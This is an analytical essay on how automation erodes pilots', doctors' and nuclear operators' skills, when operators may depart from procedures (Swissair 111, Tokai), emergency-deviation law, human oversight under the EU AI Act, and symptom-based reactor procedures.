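In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. The pilots flew a simulator with the automation on and then with various parts of it off.

The 16 pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. On arrival at the airport, with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots which way to steer switched off, they left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and the assigned altitude on 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, they never left the course and left the altitude once, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the pilots said they practised flying without both aids even sometimes.

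The 16 pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer that normally follows the route. All had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Fifteen remembered how to tune the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

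The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One altimeter lagging** | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| **One heading indicator wrong** | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
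| **All airspeed readings wrong** | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning, 8 of them at least four times |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many kept flying by the faulty instrument. When the altimeter or the heading indicator failed, pilots could find a correct reading elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who did not look at another altimeter ended up at the wrong altitude.

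This pattern resembles the result of a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall steps, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations. If the same holds in control rooms, operators who rely on automation mostly keep the skills that procedures call for least, and lose some of the reasoning they need when a procedure no longer covers the situation.

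Casner and colleagues inferred a decline from the pilots' own accounts of strong early training. They did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so some of these pilots may never have been good at sorting out conflicting instruments. Recent practice did not obviously help, since the seven who at least sometimes practised puzzling indications in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers a few familiar failures and does not carry over to others.

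Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers take this as a sign that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skills. But some people may simply be more attentive, and so daydream less and fly better.

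### Losing track of what the system is doing

A pilot whose mind has wandered may not know where the aircraft is, which is a more immediate problem than rusty skills. Laboratory experiments measure this loss of awareness more directly than they measure the loss of skill over years.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages. The analysis used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if performance improved with every step up in automation and −1 if it got worse with every step.

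More automation was associated with better performance when the system worked (+0.51, 16 studies), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, nine studies). People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29, 11 studies). No degree of automation was low enough to bring the benefits without these drawbacks, which undermines the common advice to settle for a medium level.

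The trade-off looked much steeper in the six studies that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six studies measured that performance. A steeper trade-off is plausible here, since someone who still has to choose each action must keep up with what is going on.

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand. They had no long-held skill to lose, so the results are weak evidence of how ten years of using an autopilot affects an expert. The results fit better with people losing track of the system's current state, which can happen to anyone. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think such systems behave in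 essentially unpredictable ways.

A small study of nuclear operators came closer to real work. The AP1000, a recent design of pressurised water reactor, has a computerised procedure system that displays the written steps, checks plant readings against them and keeps the operator's place. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator, in which researchers made such a system evaluate steps wrongly, lose the operators' place or stop altogether.

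*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) reports that the operators always verified the steps for themselves, whatever the system indicated, yet sometimes missed its wrong indications. These were especially hard to spot when they matched what the operators expected to see. When the system lost its place or failed completely, some operators struggled to remember which step they had reached.

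These operators did look, although part of Bainbridge's worry about monitoring was that people would stop looking. A second check catches fewer errors than one might hope if the person making it has already seen the computer's answer and thinks it likely. Forgetting which step they had reached is a simpler problem. An operator with a paper procedure marks the page and can find the mark again, but one who relies on a computer to keep track may have no record when it fails. Fernandes and colleagues think the results hint at over-reliance. A pilot study can't show how common such errors would be, or whether operators using paper from the start would have made fewer errors overall. In another simulator study that Fernandes and colleagues cite, crews did better on several tasks with computerised procedures than with paper ones.

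In interviews and tests with 19 operators at Nordic plants, where an automatic sequence starts and stops the turbine, some had difficulty understanding what they needed to do if the sequence stopped partway. The operators' procedure might have been clear to someone who knew which steps the machine had already completed.

### Doctors who had used detection software

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. Researchers judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

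Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations done with the software off, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

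Doctors may have come to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. In one experiment, doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

But the drop in the detection rate comes from comparing the months before the software arrived with the months after, so other changes that winter could also explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered the detection rate. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The largest drops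 were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high by chance.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the 28.4 percent from before they had it. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case both later rates would be low even though the software helped. The study's data do not show which explanation is correct. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

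Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, suggest that doctors may be shifting their effort, for example from scanning each frame to exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Nobody has measured whether the Polish doctors shifted their effort. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as meant to generate hypotheses. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and listed seasonal variation as another possible explanation for its result.

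Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. This time the measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

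This result is weaker evidence against the Polish one than it looks. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss. The Norwegian doctors had no software in the last phase, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. If the Polish drop was real, it may have come from doctors relaxing on the days without software more than from any lasting loss of skill.

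Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. They compared 4,712 matched examinations at one centre over three years, half of them done with software. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them when working without it. The same group wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that studies of lost skill differ too much in length, population and method to allow a definite conclusion. That seems right. The studies suggest that experienced doctors can lose some skill within months, but it is far from certain that they usually do.

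### The cases that taught newcomers

Automation can erode the skills of experienced doctors and pilots, and it can also keep newcomers from developing those skills. Easy cases are good practice for newcomers because the right answer soon becomes clear and mistakes do little harm, but these cases are also usually the easiest to automate.

The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, who had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. With the software, their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after they removed the software, but it did not. The rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, and the difference from the original rate almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for the fact that doctors with already high rates performed most of the later examinations. The less experienced doctors therefore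 performed better with the software but learned little from it, and it did them no measurable harm.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others 67 percent. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill an engineer needs when the assistant gets something wrong.

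Because the researchers assigned people at random, the assistant is the likely cause of the difference. But the trial covered one short task, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it does not show what happens over a year, when people with an assistant might complete many more tasks and learn a little from each. The same article describes accountants who had used an automated system (not an AI one) for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An employer can ask such people to relearn those tasks, but a team hired after the automation arrived may have nobody who ever knew how to do them.

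### Fewer emergencies, each handled worse

None of this shows that automation does more harm than good. People can become worse at emergencies while total harm falls, if automation prevents enough of them. The comparison is

f₁ × h₁ + n < f₀ × h₀

where f₀ is the number of emergencies a year that people handled before automation, h₀ the average harm from each, f₁ and h₁ the same figures afterwards, and n the yearly harm from failures that the automation itself introduces. Automation reduces total harm if the left side is smaller.

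In the example at the start, f falls from 2 to 0.1. If we ignore n, automation reduces total harm as long as each remaining emergency does less than 20 times as much harm as the old average. The margin is smaller if the remaining emergencies are the hard ones, because those already did more harm than average. Suppose that of 20 events in a decade, 19 are easy and do 1 unit of harm each, while one is hard and does 10, for a total of 29. If automation removes all the easy events, total harm still falls unless the crew handles the hard one so much worse that it does at least 2.9 times as much harm as before.

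If the hard event does 1,000 units of harm, the total before automation is 1,019, and a loss of skill that makes the hard event's outcome 2 percent worse would cancel the benefit. This argument for automation is therefore strongest where many ordinary events cause most of the harm, as in colonoscopy, and weakest where a few disasters cause most of it, as in a nuclear plant.

Automation may also prevent some of the hard events, because a fast automatic response can stop a small fault from growing into a large one. In a reactor, this benefit could easily outweigh any loss of skill among the crew.

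Defenders of automation also argue that it frees people's attention, which could help them handle the events that remain. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2014 meta-analysis, three of eight studies found that people did better on a second task when they had more automation, and the other five found no relation. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots had more attention to spare when the autopilot was on, and spent some of it thinking about other things.

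Benefits in ordinary use are easier to find. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which detection software significantly raised the adenoma detection rate for doctors at every skill level. If the software is nearly always on, even a real loss of unaided skill may harm few patients. The loss would matter more at a hospital that often has to work without the software.

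To settle the question for a particular industry, researchers would need to know how many faults the automation handled alone, most of which accident reports leave out, as well as how many it handed over to people. They would need the harm from each event that people handled, sorted by difficulty, because otherwise a harder mix of cases would look like a loss of skill. They would also need the harm from failures that the automation caused, and a record of how recently each operator had practised. For colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without the software in a random order. These trials would measure only detection, and finding out how many patients later developed cancer would take years of follow-up. Nobody can randomise reactor accidents, but a company that automates similar sites one at a time could compare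 those that have the new system with those still waiting for it.

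## When operators may depart from a rule, and who is blamed

An operator who has kept in practice still has to decide whether to use that skill when doing so would depart from the written instructions. The decision carries personal as well as technical risk, because managers, investigators and courts may later judge it with information the operator did not have.

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, built on earlier work by Woods and Shattuck to describe a double bind for operators. When the outcome is bad, people blame operators for rigidity if they kept to a procedure that did not fit, and for a violation if they adapted it without fully understanding the situation. Dekker thought stricter enforcement made this worse, because operators would want more evidence before departing from a procedure and might not have time to collect it.

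Some simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the pilots of an airliner smell smoke, and p is the chance that there is a fire. If there is no fire, a rushed landing does harm C, because a heavy aircraft may run off the runway. If there is one, delay does harm D. The pilots should hurry when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

If, to use invented figures, a needless rushed landing does 1 unit of harm (C) and failing to hurry when there is a fire does 100 (D), the pilots should hurry once the chance of a fire is above about 1 percent. If they also expect punishment for a needless rushed landing, and this weighs on them like another 24 units of harm, they will wait until the chance reaches 20 percent. Conversely, an airline that punished slowness would get more needless emergency landings.

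### Swissair Flight 111

Dekker's main example was Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva on 2 September 1998. The smoke checklist took more time to complete than the crew had left before the aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

According to the January 1999 *Wall Street Journal* article that Dekker relied on, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and dump fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists and put off the decision about fuel. Dekker described this as rote rule-following, disconnected from what was happening to the aircraft. He acknowledged that the crew did not know how bad the damage was, or whether they could land safely without dumping fuel.

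The official findings came out on 27 March 2003, according to ALPA's *Swissair 111*, an article from the American pilots' union. That was about two months after the journal had accepted Dekker's paper. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* has this timeline:

| Minutes and seconds after the first smell | What happened |
|---|---|
| **0:00** | The pilots noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit |
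| **2:36** | They judged that smoke was visible |
| **3:37** | They made an urgency call, one level below an emergency, and asked to go to Boston, about 300 nautical miles behind them |
| **4:58** | They decided on Halifax, about 56 miles ahead, which the controller had suggested |
| **10:16** | They decided to dump fuel, and soon turned south, away from the airport |
| **13:07** | They switched off the cabin power, the first item on the checklist for smoke of unknown origin |
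| **13:31** | The autopilot disconnected and other systems began to fail |
| **14:04** | They declared an emergency |
| **20:40** | The aircraft hit the water |

The investigators found no sign that the crew had started any checklist straight away, though the crew may have taken the first step of the air-conditioning smoke checklist, which the flight recorder did not register. About 12 minutes after the first smell, one of them mentioned that checklist in a remark accidentally transmitted over the radio. This evidence gives little support to the claim that the captain let the aircraft burn while he read out instructions.

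A mistaken diagnosis explains the delay better. The pilots thought the smoke came from the air conditioning, and the industry regarded such smoke as a minor hazard. They did not know Halifax airport and did not have its charts to hand. The cabin crew were serving a meal, and the aircraft was above its normal landing weight. If the smoke was harmless, a rushed landing at night was the bigger danger. The investigators thought other crews would probably have read the signs the same way. Pilots did not know that the space above the ceiling contained a lot of flammable material, and in simulator training the smoke usually cleared soon after they took the right steps.

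The investigators also concluded that the crew could not have landed safely even if they had diverted immediately. If they had begun an emergency descent during the urgency call and flown it perfectly, with everything working, they could have landed at 01:27 Universal Time at the earliest. But systems had started to fail nearly three minutes before that, and by about 01:25 the fire was coming through the cockpit ceiling. Heat might also have disabled the brakes, in which case the aircraft could not have stopped on the runway. The crew started down nearly a minute and a half after the ideal moment, which would have added at least two or three minutes of manoeuvring.

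Swissair 111 is an example of how people assign blame. It does not show that following procedures cost lives, since the co-pilot's plan would have failed too. The captain looked rigid to people who had read only the newspaper account. If he had agreed to hurry and the aircraft had crashed near the runway, critics could have blamed his haste just as easily.

The written guidance was also flawed. Swissair's manual told pilots to land at the nearest emergency airport if smoke from an unknown source was "persistent", but the checklist did not mention landing until its last item. The investigators reviewed several smoke checklists and found too little emphasis on treating any smoke as a possible fire. In the arithmetic above, the industry had set p too low. A rule requiring crews to prepare for landing at the first unexplained smoke would correct this, and captains would not need the courage to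 ignore the checklist.

The only checklist item that the crew certainly carried out, switching off the cabin power, may have made things worse. It stopped the fans that had been drawing air towards the back of the aircraft, so the flow above the ceiling reversed and carried hot gases towards the cockpit.

### Rules as limits and rules as resources

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposed views of what a rule is. In the first, managers and experts impose rules as fixed, comprehensive limits on operators' choices and try to suppress violations. In the second, rules are local and changeable, operators are experts who help to make them, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to varied conditions. Dekker drew much the same contrast and favoured the second view, describing procedures as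 "resources for action".

People who write rules in advance have time, test data and reports from many sites, most of which an operator in the middle of a job lacks. Shared rules also let colleagues who have never met predict each other's actions. Dekker accepted that commercial aviation is the usual example of how much standardisation can help.

Another argument for strict limits is that personal experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal accident each time it is used. A team that uses it once a week for ten years has about a 95 percent chance of having no fatal accident, and will then probably conclude that the shortcut is safe. If 100 teams do the same, they can expect about five fatal accidents between them. An engineer who has analysed the hazard may know the risk, but the teams cannot learn it from their own work.

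On 30 September 1999, three workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, departed from the approved process to save time. Enough enriched uranium in a compact volume of liquid will start a chain reaction, so the process used a narrow vessel and limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium. The workers instead mixed the solution in steel buckets and poured solution containing about 16 kilograms of uranium into a wide tank. This started a chain reaction that lasted about 20 hours, and two of the workers died from the radiation.

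The approved procedure was sound, and following it would have prevented the accident. But the workers had learned little about what causes a chain reaction, so they did not understand that the vessel's shape protected them from one. JCO, the company that ran the plant, had also added the buckets to its own manual without the regulator's approval, so managers had already weakened the method that the workers departed from on the day of the accident.

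The case for letting operators adapt procedures starts from ordinary work. When staff in a labour dispute "work to rule", they do exactly what the rules require, and the work slows down or stops. Aircraft mechanics often lack the right part or tool, or have only half an hour to prepare an aircraft with several faults. Dekker reported that their supervisors take a signature to mean the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean they got the job done. Researchers in the 1980s found that aircraft carrier crews had written down little of how they worked, yet the ships had a remarkable safety record.

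Departing from a rule can also save lives. Dekker cited the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana, where, by his account, the firefighters who died were those who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required. Hollnagel and Dekker write that there is ample evidence that non-compliance can be safer in non-standard situations, but an operator can't tell from this claim when it would be.

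Dekker also argued that departures from procedure are about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. But such a comparison would group together very different actions, such as pouring uranium into the wrong tank and starting an auxiliary power unit before the checklist calls for it. The captain of Flight 1549 knew what that unit was for and what would happen if he started it early, while the workers at Tokai did not know what the narrow vessel was for. An operator who understands the danger a rule guards against can judge much better when the rule no longer applies, which is a reason to explain rules as well as enforce them.

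Adaptation can also become dangerous gradually. Companies often write rules for the worst case, so on most days people can relax them without harm. Each success makes the relaxed version seem normal, and the next departure starts from there. Dekker therefore wanted organisations to keep monitoring the gap between procedure and practice, and to find out why it exists before ordering people to close it. Hale and Borys similarly centred their proposals on monitoring and changing rules. At Tokai, that would have meant asking a specialist in chain reactions about the buckets when workers first used them. Monitoring and revising rules seems the best way to combine the two views for routine work, but it is little help to a crew that discovers during an emergency that a procedure doesn't fit the situation.

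### Legal permission to depart

American law lets certain people break certain rules in such emergencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. The pilot doesn't need prior approval, but must send the FAA a written report afterwards if it asks for one.

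The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives pilots of small drones almost the same permission.

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is narrower. It covers departures from a plant's licence conditions and its technical specifications, which are the binding limits on how the plant may run. The company that holds the licence may depart from them only if:

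- there is an emergency, and the action is reasonable
- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety
- no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

Paragraph (y) requires approval before anyone acts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that the lowest-ranking person who may give it under that paragraph is a licensed senior operator. The commission's earlier proposal, *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*, presented the permission to depart from a rule as a clarification.

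A newer, optional set of regulations for commercial reactors repeats these conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" give the approval at plants that the regulations class as "self-reliant" in dealing with accidents.

The difference in who must approve makes sense because a pilot may have seconds and only one colleague, while a control room has several people and usually a few minutes. A second opinion is therefore easy to get in a control room, and it may catch a bad idea.

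The phrase "immediately apparent" also gives nuclear operators some protection from hindsight. A senior operator has to prove only that no lawful alternative was apparent at the time, not that none existed. If an analyst finds a better option after six months of work, that does not show that the operator broke the rule.

These permissions have two limits. Both texts concern government rules, and neither mentions a company's own checklists, so an employer may still discipline someone for an action that the law allows. The permissions also depend on the operator recognising an emergency. The American rule did not apply to the crew of Swissair 111, but it would have made little difference, because they did not think they had an emergency until 14 minutes after they first noticed a smell.

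### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses similar questions for software. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or as safety components in electricity and water supply. It largely leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety laws, so it does not directly govern autopilots.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. In any particular situation, they must be able to disregard or reverse the output, or bring the system to a stop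 in a safe state.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

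As of December 2026, neither article binds providers or deployers of high-risk systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply.

The two articles deal with instructions that turn out to be dangerous, but not with situations the instructions don't cover. The provider has to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, so the instructions, like any other procedure, can leave out unforeseen ones. When the instructions don't cover a situation, the overseer has a general power to override or stop the system but no guidance on when to use it. Neither article contains a provision, like the American permissions, that lets a deployer depart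 from the instructions in an emergency and sets out who must approve the departure.

Stopping is a sensible default for software that ranks job applicants, because someone can read the applications instead. It is much less suitable for software that helps run an electricity network, where a sudden halt may cause the harm the overseer wanted to prevent. Article 14 assumes that a safe state exists and that the overseer can reach it in time. Bainbridge had already raised this problem about shutting down industrial plants.

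### The moral crumple zone

The Act places these duties on organisations, but after an accident people often look first at whoever was at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, an operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

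Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* draws on Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Elish argued that automation had taken away much of the pilots' practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment, while public accounts focused on their mistakes.

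*Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) cites surveys that attributed 70 to 82 percent of incidents in anaesthesia, and more than 70 percent in aviation, to human error. Cook and Woods argue that attributing an incident to human error is a social judgement made in hindsight, not a scientific finding, because people rarely do it unless something has gone wrong or nearly has. The figures fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, but they would look much the same if operators really did make most of the mistakes. To count as a moral crumple zone, a case needs an operator who had little control and who took more of the blame than that control justified.

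The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident named inappropriate operator action as the main factor that turned a small incident into a serious accident. The operators did turn down the emergency pumps, but a misleading light and a firm rule had led them to do so. The commission recognised much of this and traced their actions to poor training, unclear procedures and the industry's failure to learn from earlier events, so it did not leave the blame with the operators.

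Boeing counted on 737 MAX pilots to correct a system that, as Hollnagel and Dekker point out, nobody had told them about. The official reports criticised Boeing as well as the pilots.

Other cases do not fit this pattern well. The Canadian investigators did not fault the pilots of Swissair 111, who had almost no chance of survival. The pilots were criticized elsewhere, including in a paper that warned against judging operators in hindsight. After Flight 1549, the public gave the captain most of the credit, although the aircraft's flight computers had also helped. In its account of the October 2025 outage, Amazon Web Services attributed the failure to its own automation and did not single out any employee.

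At Tokai, the workers handled the buckets themselves, so they were not shielding an automated system from blame. A Japanese court fined JCO in 2003 and gave suspended prison sentences to six of its staff. They included the leader of the work team, who had survived a large dose of radiation, as well as managers who had allowed the method, among them the head of the plant.

This sample probably understates the problem, since most of it comes from official investigations, and some investigators, such as the Canadian board, have no power to assign fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed in disciplinary hearings, prosecutions or newspapers, and companies seldom publish records of their disciplinary hearings. Elish's argument rests on a few well-chosen cases, which show a real pattern but not how often it occurs.

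Her idea may be most useful before an accident, as a check on oversight arrangements like those in the AI Act. A company could appoint an overseer, provide a stop button and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Article 26 makes this harder by requiring overseers to have competence and authority, but it sets no limit on how many systems one person may watch and no minimum time for decisions. A regulator could ask how often overseers have stopped the system, how much time they had, and what happened to those who stopped it when nothing was wrong.

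## Procedures, displays and training for unforeseen events

Legal permission to depart from a procedure is of little use to operators who cannot tell what is wrong or what else to do. Since Three Mile Island, engineers have tried writing procedures that work without a diagnosis, designing displays that make strange faults easier to see, training crews for surprises, and letting machines shut a plant down automatically. The evidence for these methods varies widely, and all of them leave some of the work to control room operators.

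### Procedures that work without a diagnosis

An event-based procedure covers one kind of accident, such as a burst steam generator tube, so the crew has to identify the accident before choosing the procedure. If they misidentify it, every later step may be wrong. A symptom-based procedure starts from plant readings instead. It relies on the fact that, whatever has broken, a reactor stays safe as long as a few conditions, called safety functions, hold.

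The emergency guidelines for American reactors designed by Westinghouse have crews check six of them:

1. Has the chain reaction stopped? If not, insert the control rods or add boron, which absorbs neutrons.
2. Is the core cool enough? If not, force in more water.
3. Can the steam generators carry the heat away? If not, restore their water supply or find another way to release heat.
4. Is the reactor vessel safe from cooling too fast while under pressure? If not, slow the cooling and lower the pressure.
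5. Is the containment holding? If the pressure inside it is too high, spray water to bring it down.
6. Is there the right amount of water in the reactor circuit? If not, add some or drain some.

The crew deals with the most serious problem first and, if two problems are equally serious, follows this order. It repeats the checks until the emergency ends.

If the six questions are yes-or-no, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers, but the crew needs instructions for only six failed functions. By comparison, a plant with 200 components has more than 1.3 million possible combinations of three failed components. The order of the list also matters. The crew at Three Mile Island cut the flow of water to the core to keep the pressuriser from overfilling, although preventing overfilling comes last on this list.

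American plants use these checks alongside event-based procedures. France went further with "state-controlled operation", in which procedures aim to bring the reactor back to an acceptable state without considering what caused the trouble. Appell and Chambon (1998) write that France introduced this approach in the early 1980s, partly because it had so many reactors, and that the idea then spread to other countries.

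Roth and colleagues provide some evidence that the method works. They judged that even crews following the procedures by rote would have avoided severe core damage, but nobody ran the exercises to the end that way.

Restoring one function can harm another. At Halden, for example, two crews overcooled the reactor vessel by prolonged emergency injection. The priority order specifies which problem a crew should address first, but not how far the crew can go before the remedy causes another problem.

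The method also fails without working instruments, as it did at Fukushima. According to IRSN's *Études et recherches dans le domaine des facteurs organisationnels et humains* (2017), a review by the French nuclear safety institute, operators there read their emergency manuals by torchlight, but the manuals did not help them.

### The N4 reactors and the leak at Civaux

The French utility EDF put its state-based procedures on screen in its four N4 reactors, two at Chooz and two at Civaux, which started up in the late 1990s. Each procedure is a flowchart of mostly yes-or-no questions. The operator moves through it with a trackball and arrow keys, and the same screen shows the readings needed for each question. The computer works out its own answer from the sensors and marks the link in red if the operator's answer differs. The operator can accept the correction or "force" the step. As conditions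 change, the computer also rechecks earlier answers and alerts the operator if one is no longer true.

In *Les systèmes informatiques dans l'industrie nucléaire*, an issue of the magazine published by the French nuclear regulator ASN, an EDF manager explains the reasoning. With paper procedures, operators had to go through the flowchart repeatedly to find out whether the plant's state had changed. The N4 computer does this for them, which should give them more time to think. EDF let operators overrule it because they might know something that no sensor could detect. The system had 3,500 pages of procedures. EDF tested the control room in more than 500 simulator trials, each lasting 4 to 24 hours.

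EDF reported that operators found the system easy to learn. The safety institute, working with academic researchers, studied recordings of several trials to find out how the operators had been thinking. It found that operators who strictly followed the steps in order tended to become passive and sometimes had trouble taking the initiative when they needed to. They could answer each question without forming a view of how the plant's condition was likely to develop.

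Other operators did form a view, but it conflicted with the procedure. An operator might be watching a trend while the question on screen concerned only the present value, or might want to take an urgent action that came later in the written order. Some resolved the conflict by reading ahead and finding the action a few steps later. Others abandoned the guidance, at the risk of becoming completely disoriented. IRSN does not report how often each happened.

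Soon afterwards, at about 8 p.m. on 12 May 1998, staff at Civaux 1 detected a leak of roughly 30 cubic metres of water an hour from the circuit that cools the reactor after shutdown. ASN's *Les relations internationales bilatérales* (1998), another issue of the regulator's magazine, reports that the reactor had been off since 7 May. The water came from an 18-centimetre crack in a pipe bend. The circuit has two independent halves, and the sound half kept the fuel cool while an automatic system replaced the lost water. Operators isolated the damaged half at about 5 a.m., by which time some 300 cubic metres had drained into the reactor building's sumps.

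The operators had decided to take actions that the on-screen procedure did not call for, because they thought its strategy did not fully suit the situation. Fernandes and colleagues, drawing on an earlier French account, report that working outside the system slowed the operators down. The researchers do not specify the actions or how long the delay lasted, so we cannot blame the procedure for all nine hours. The EDF manager wrote that the incident had exposed weak points in how the instruments, the automatic processing, the computer's monitoring and the procedures fitted together.

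The same French account noted signs that N4 operators over-relied on the system and accepted its recommendations when in doubt. Operators who usually follow the computer get little practice at working without it, so they are likely to be slow to leave it on the rare occasion when that seems necessary.

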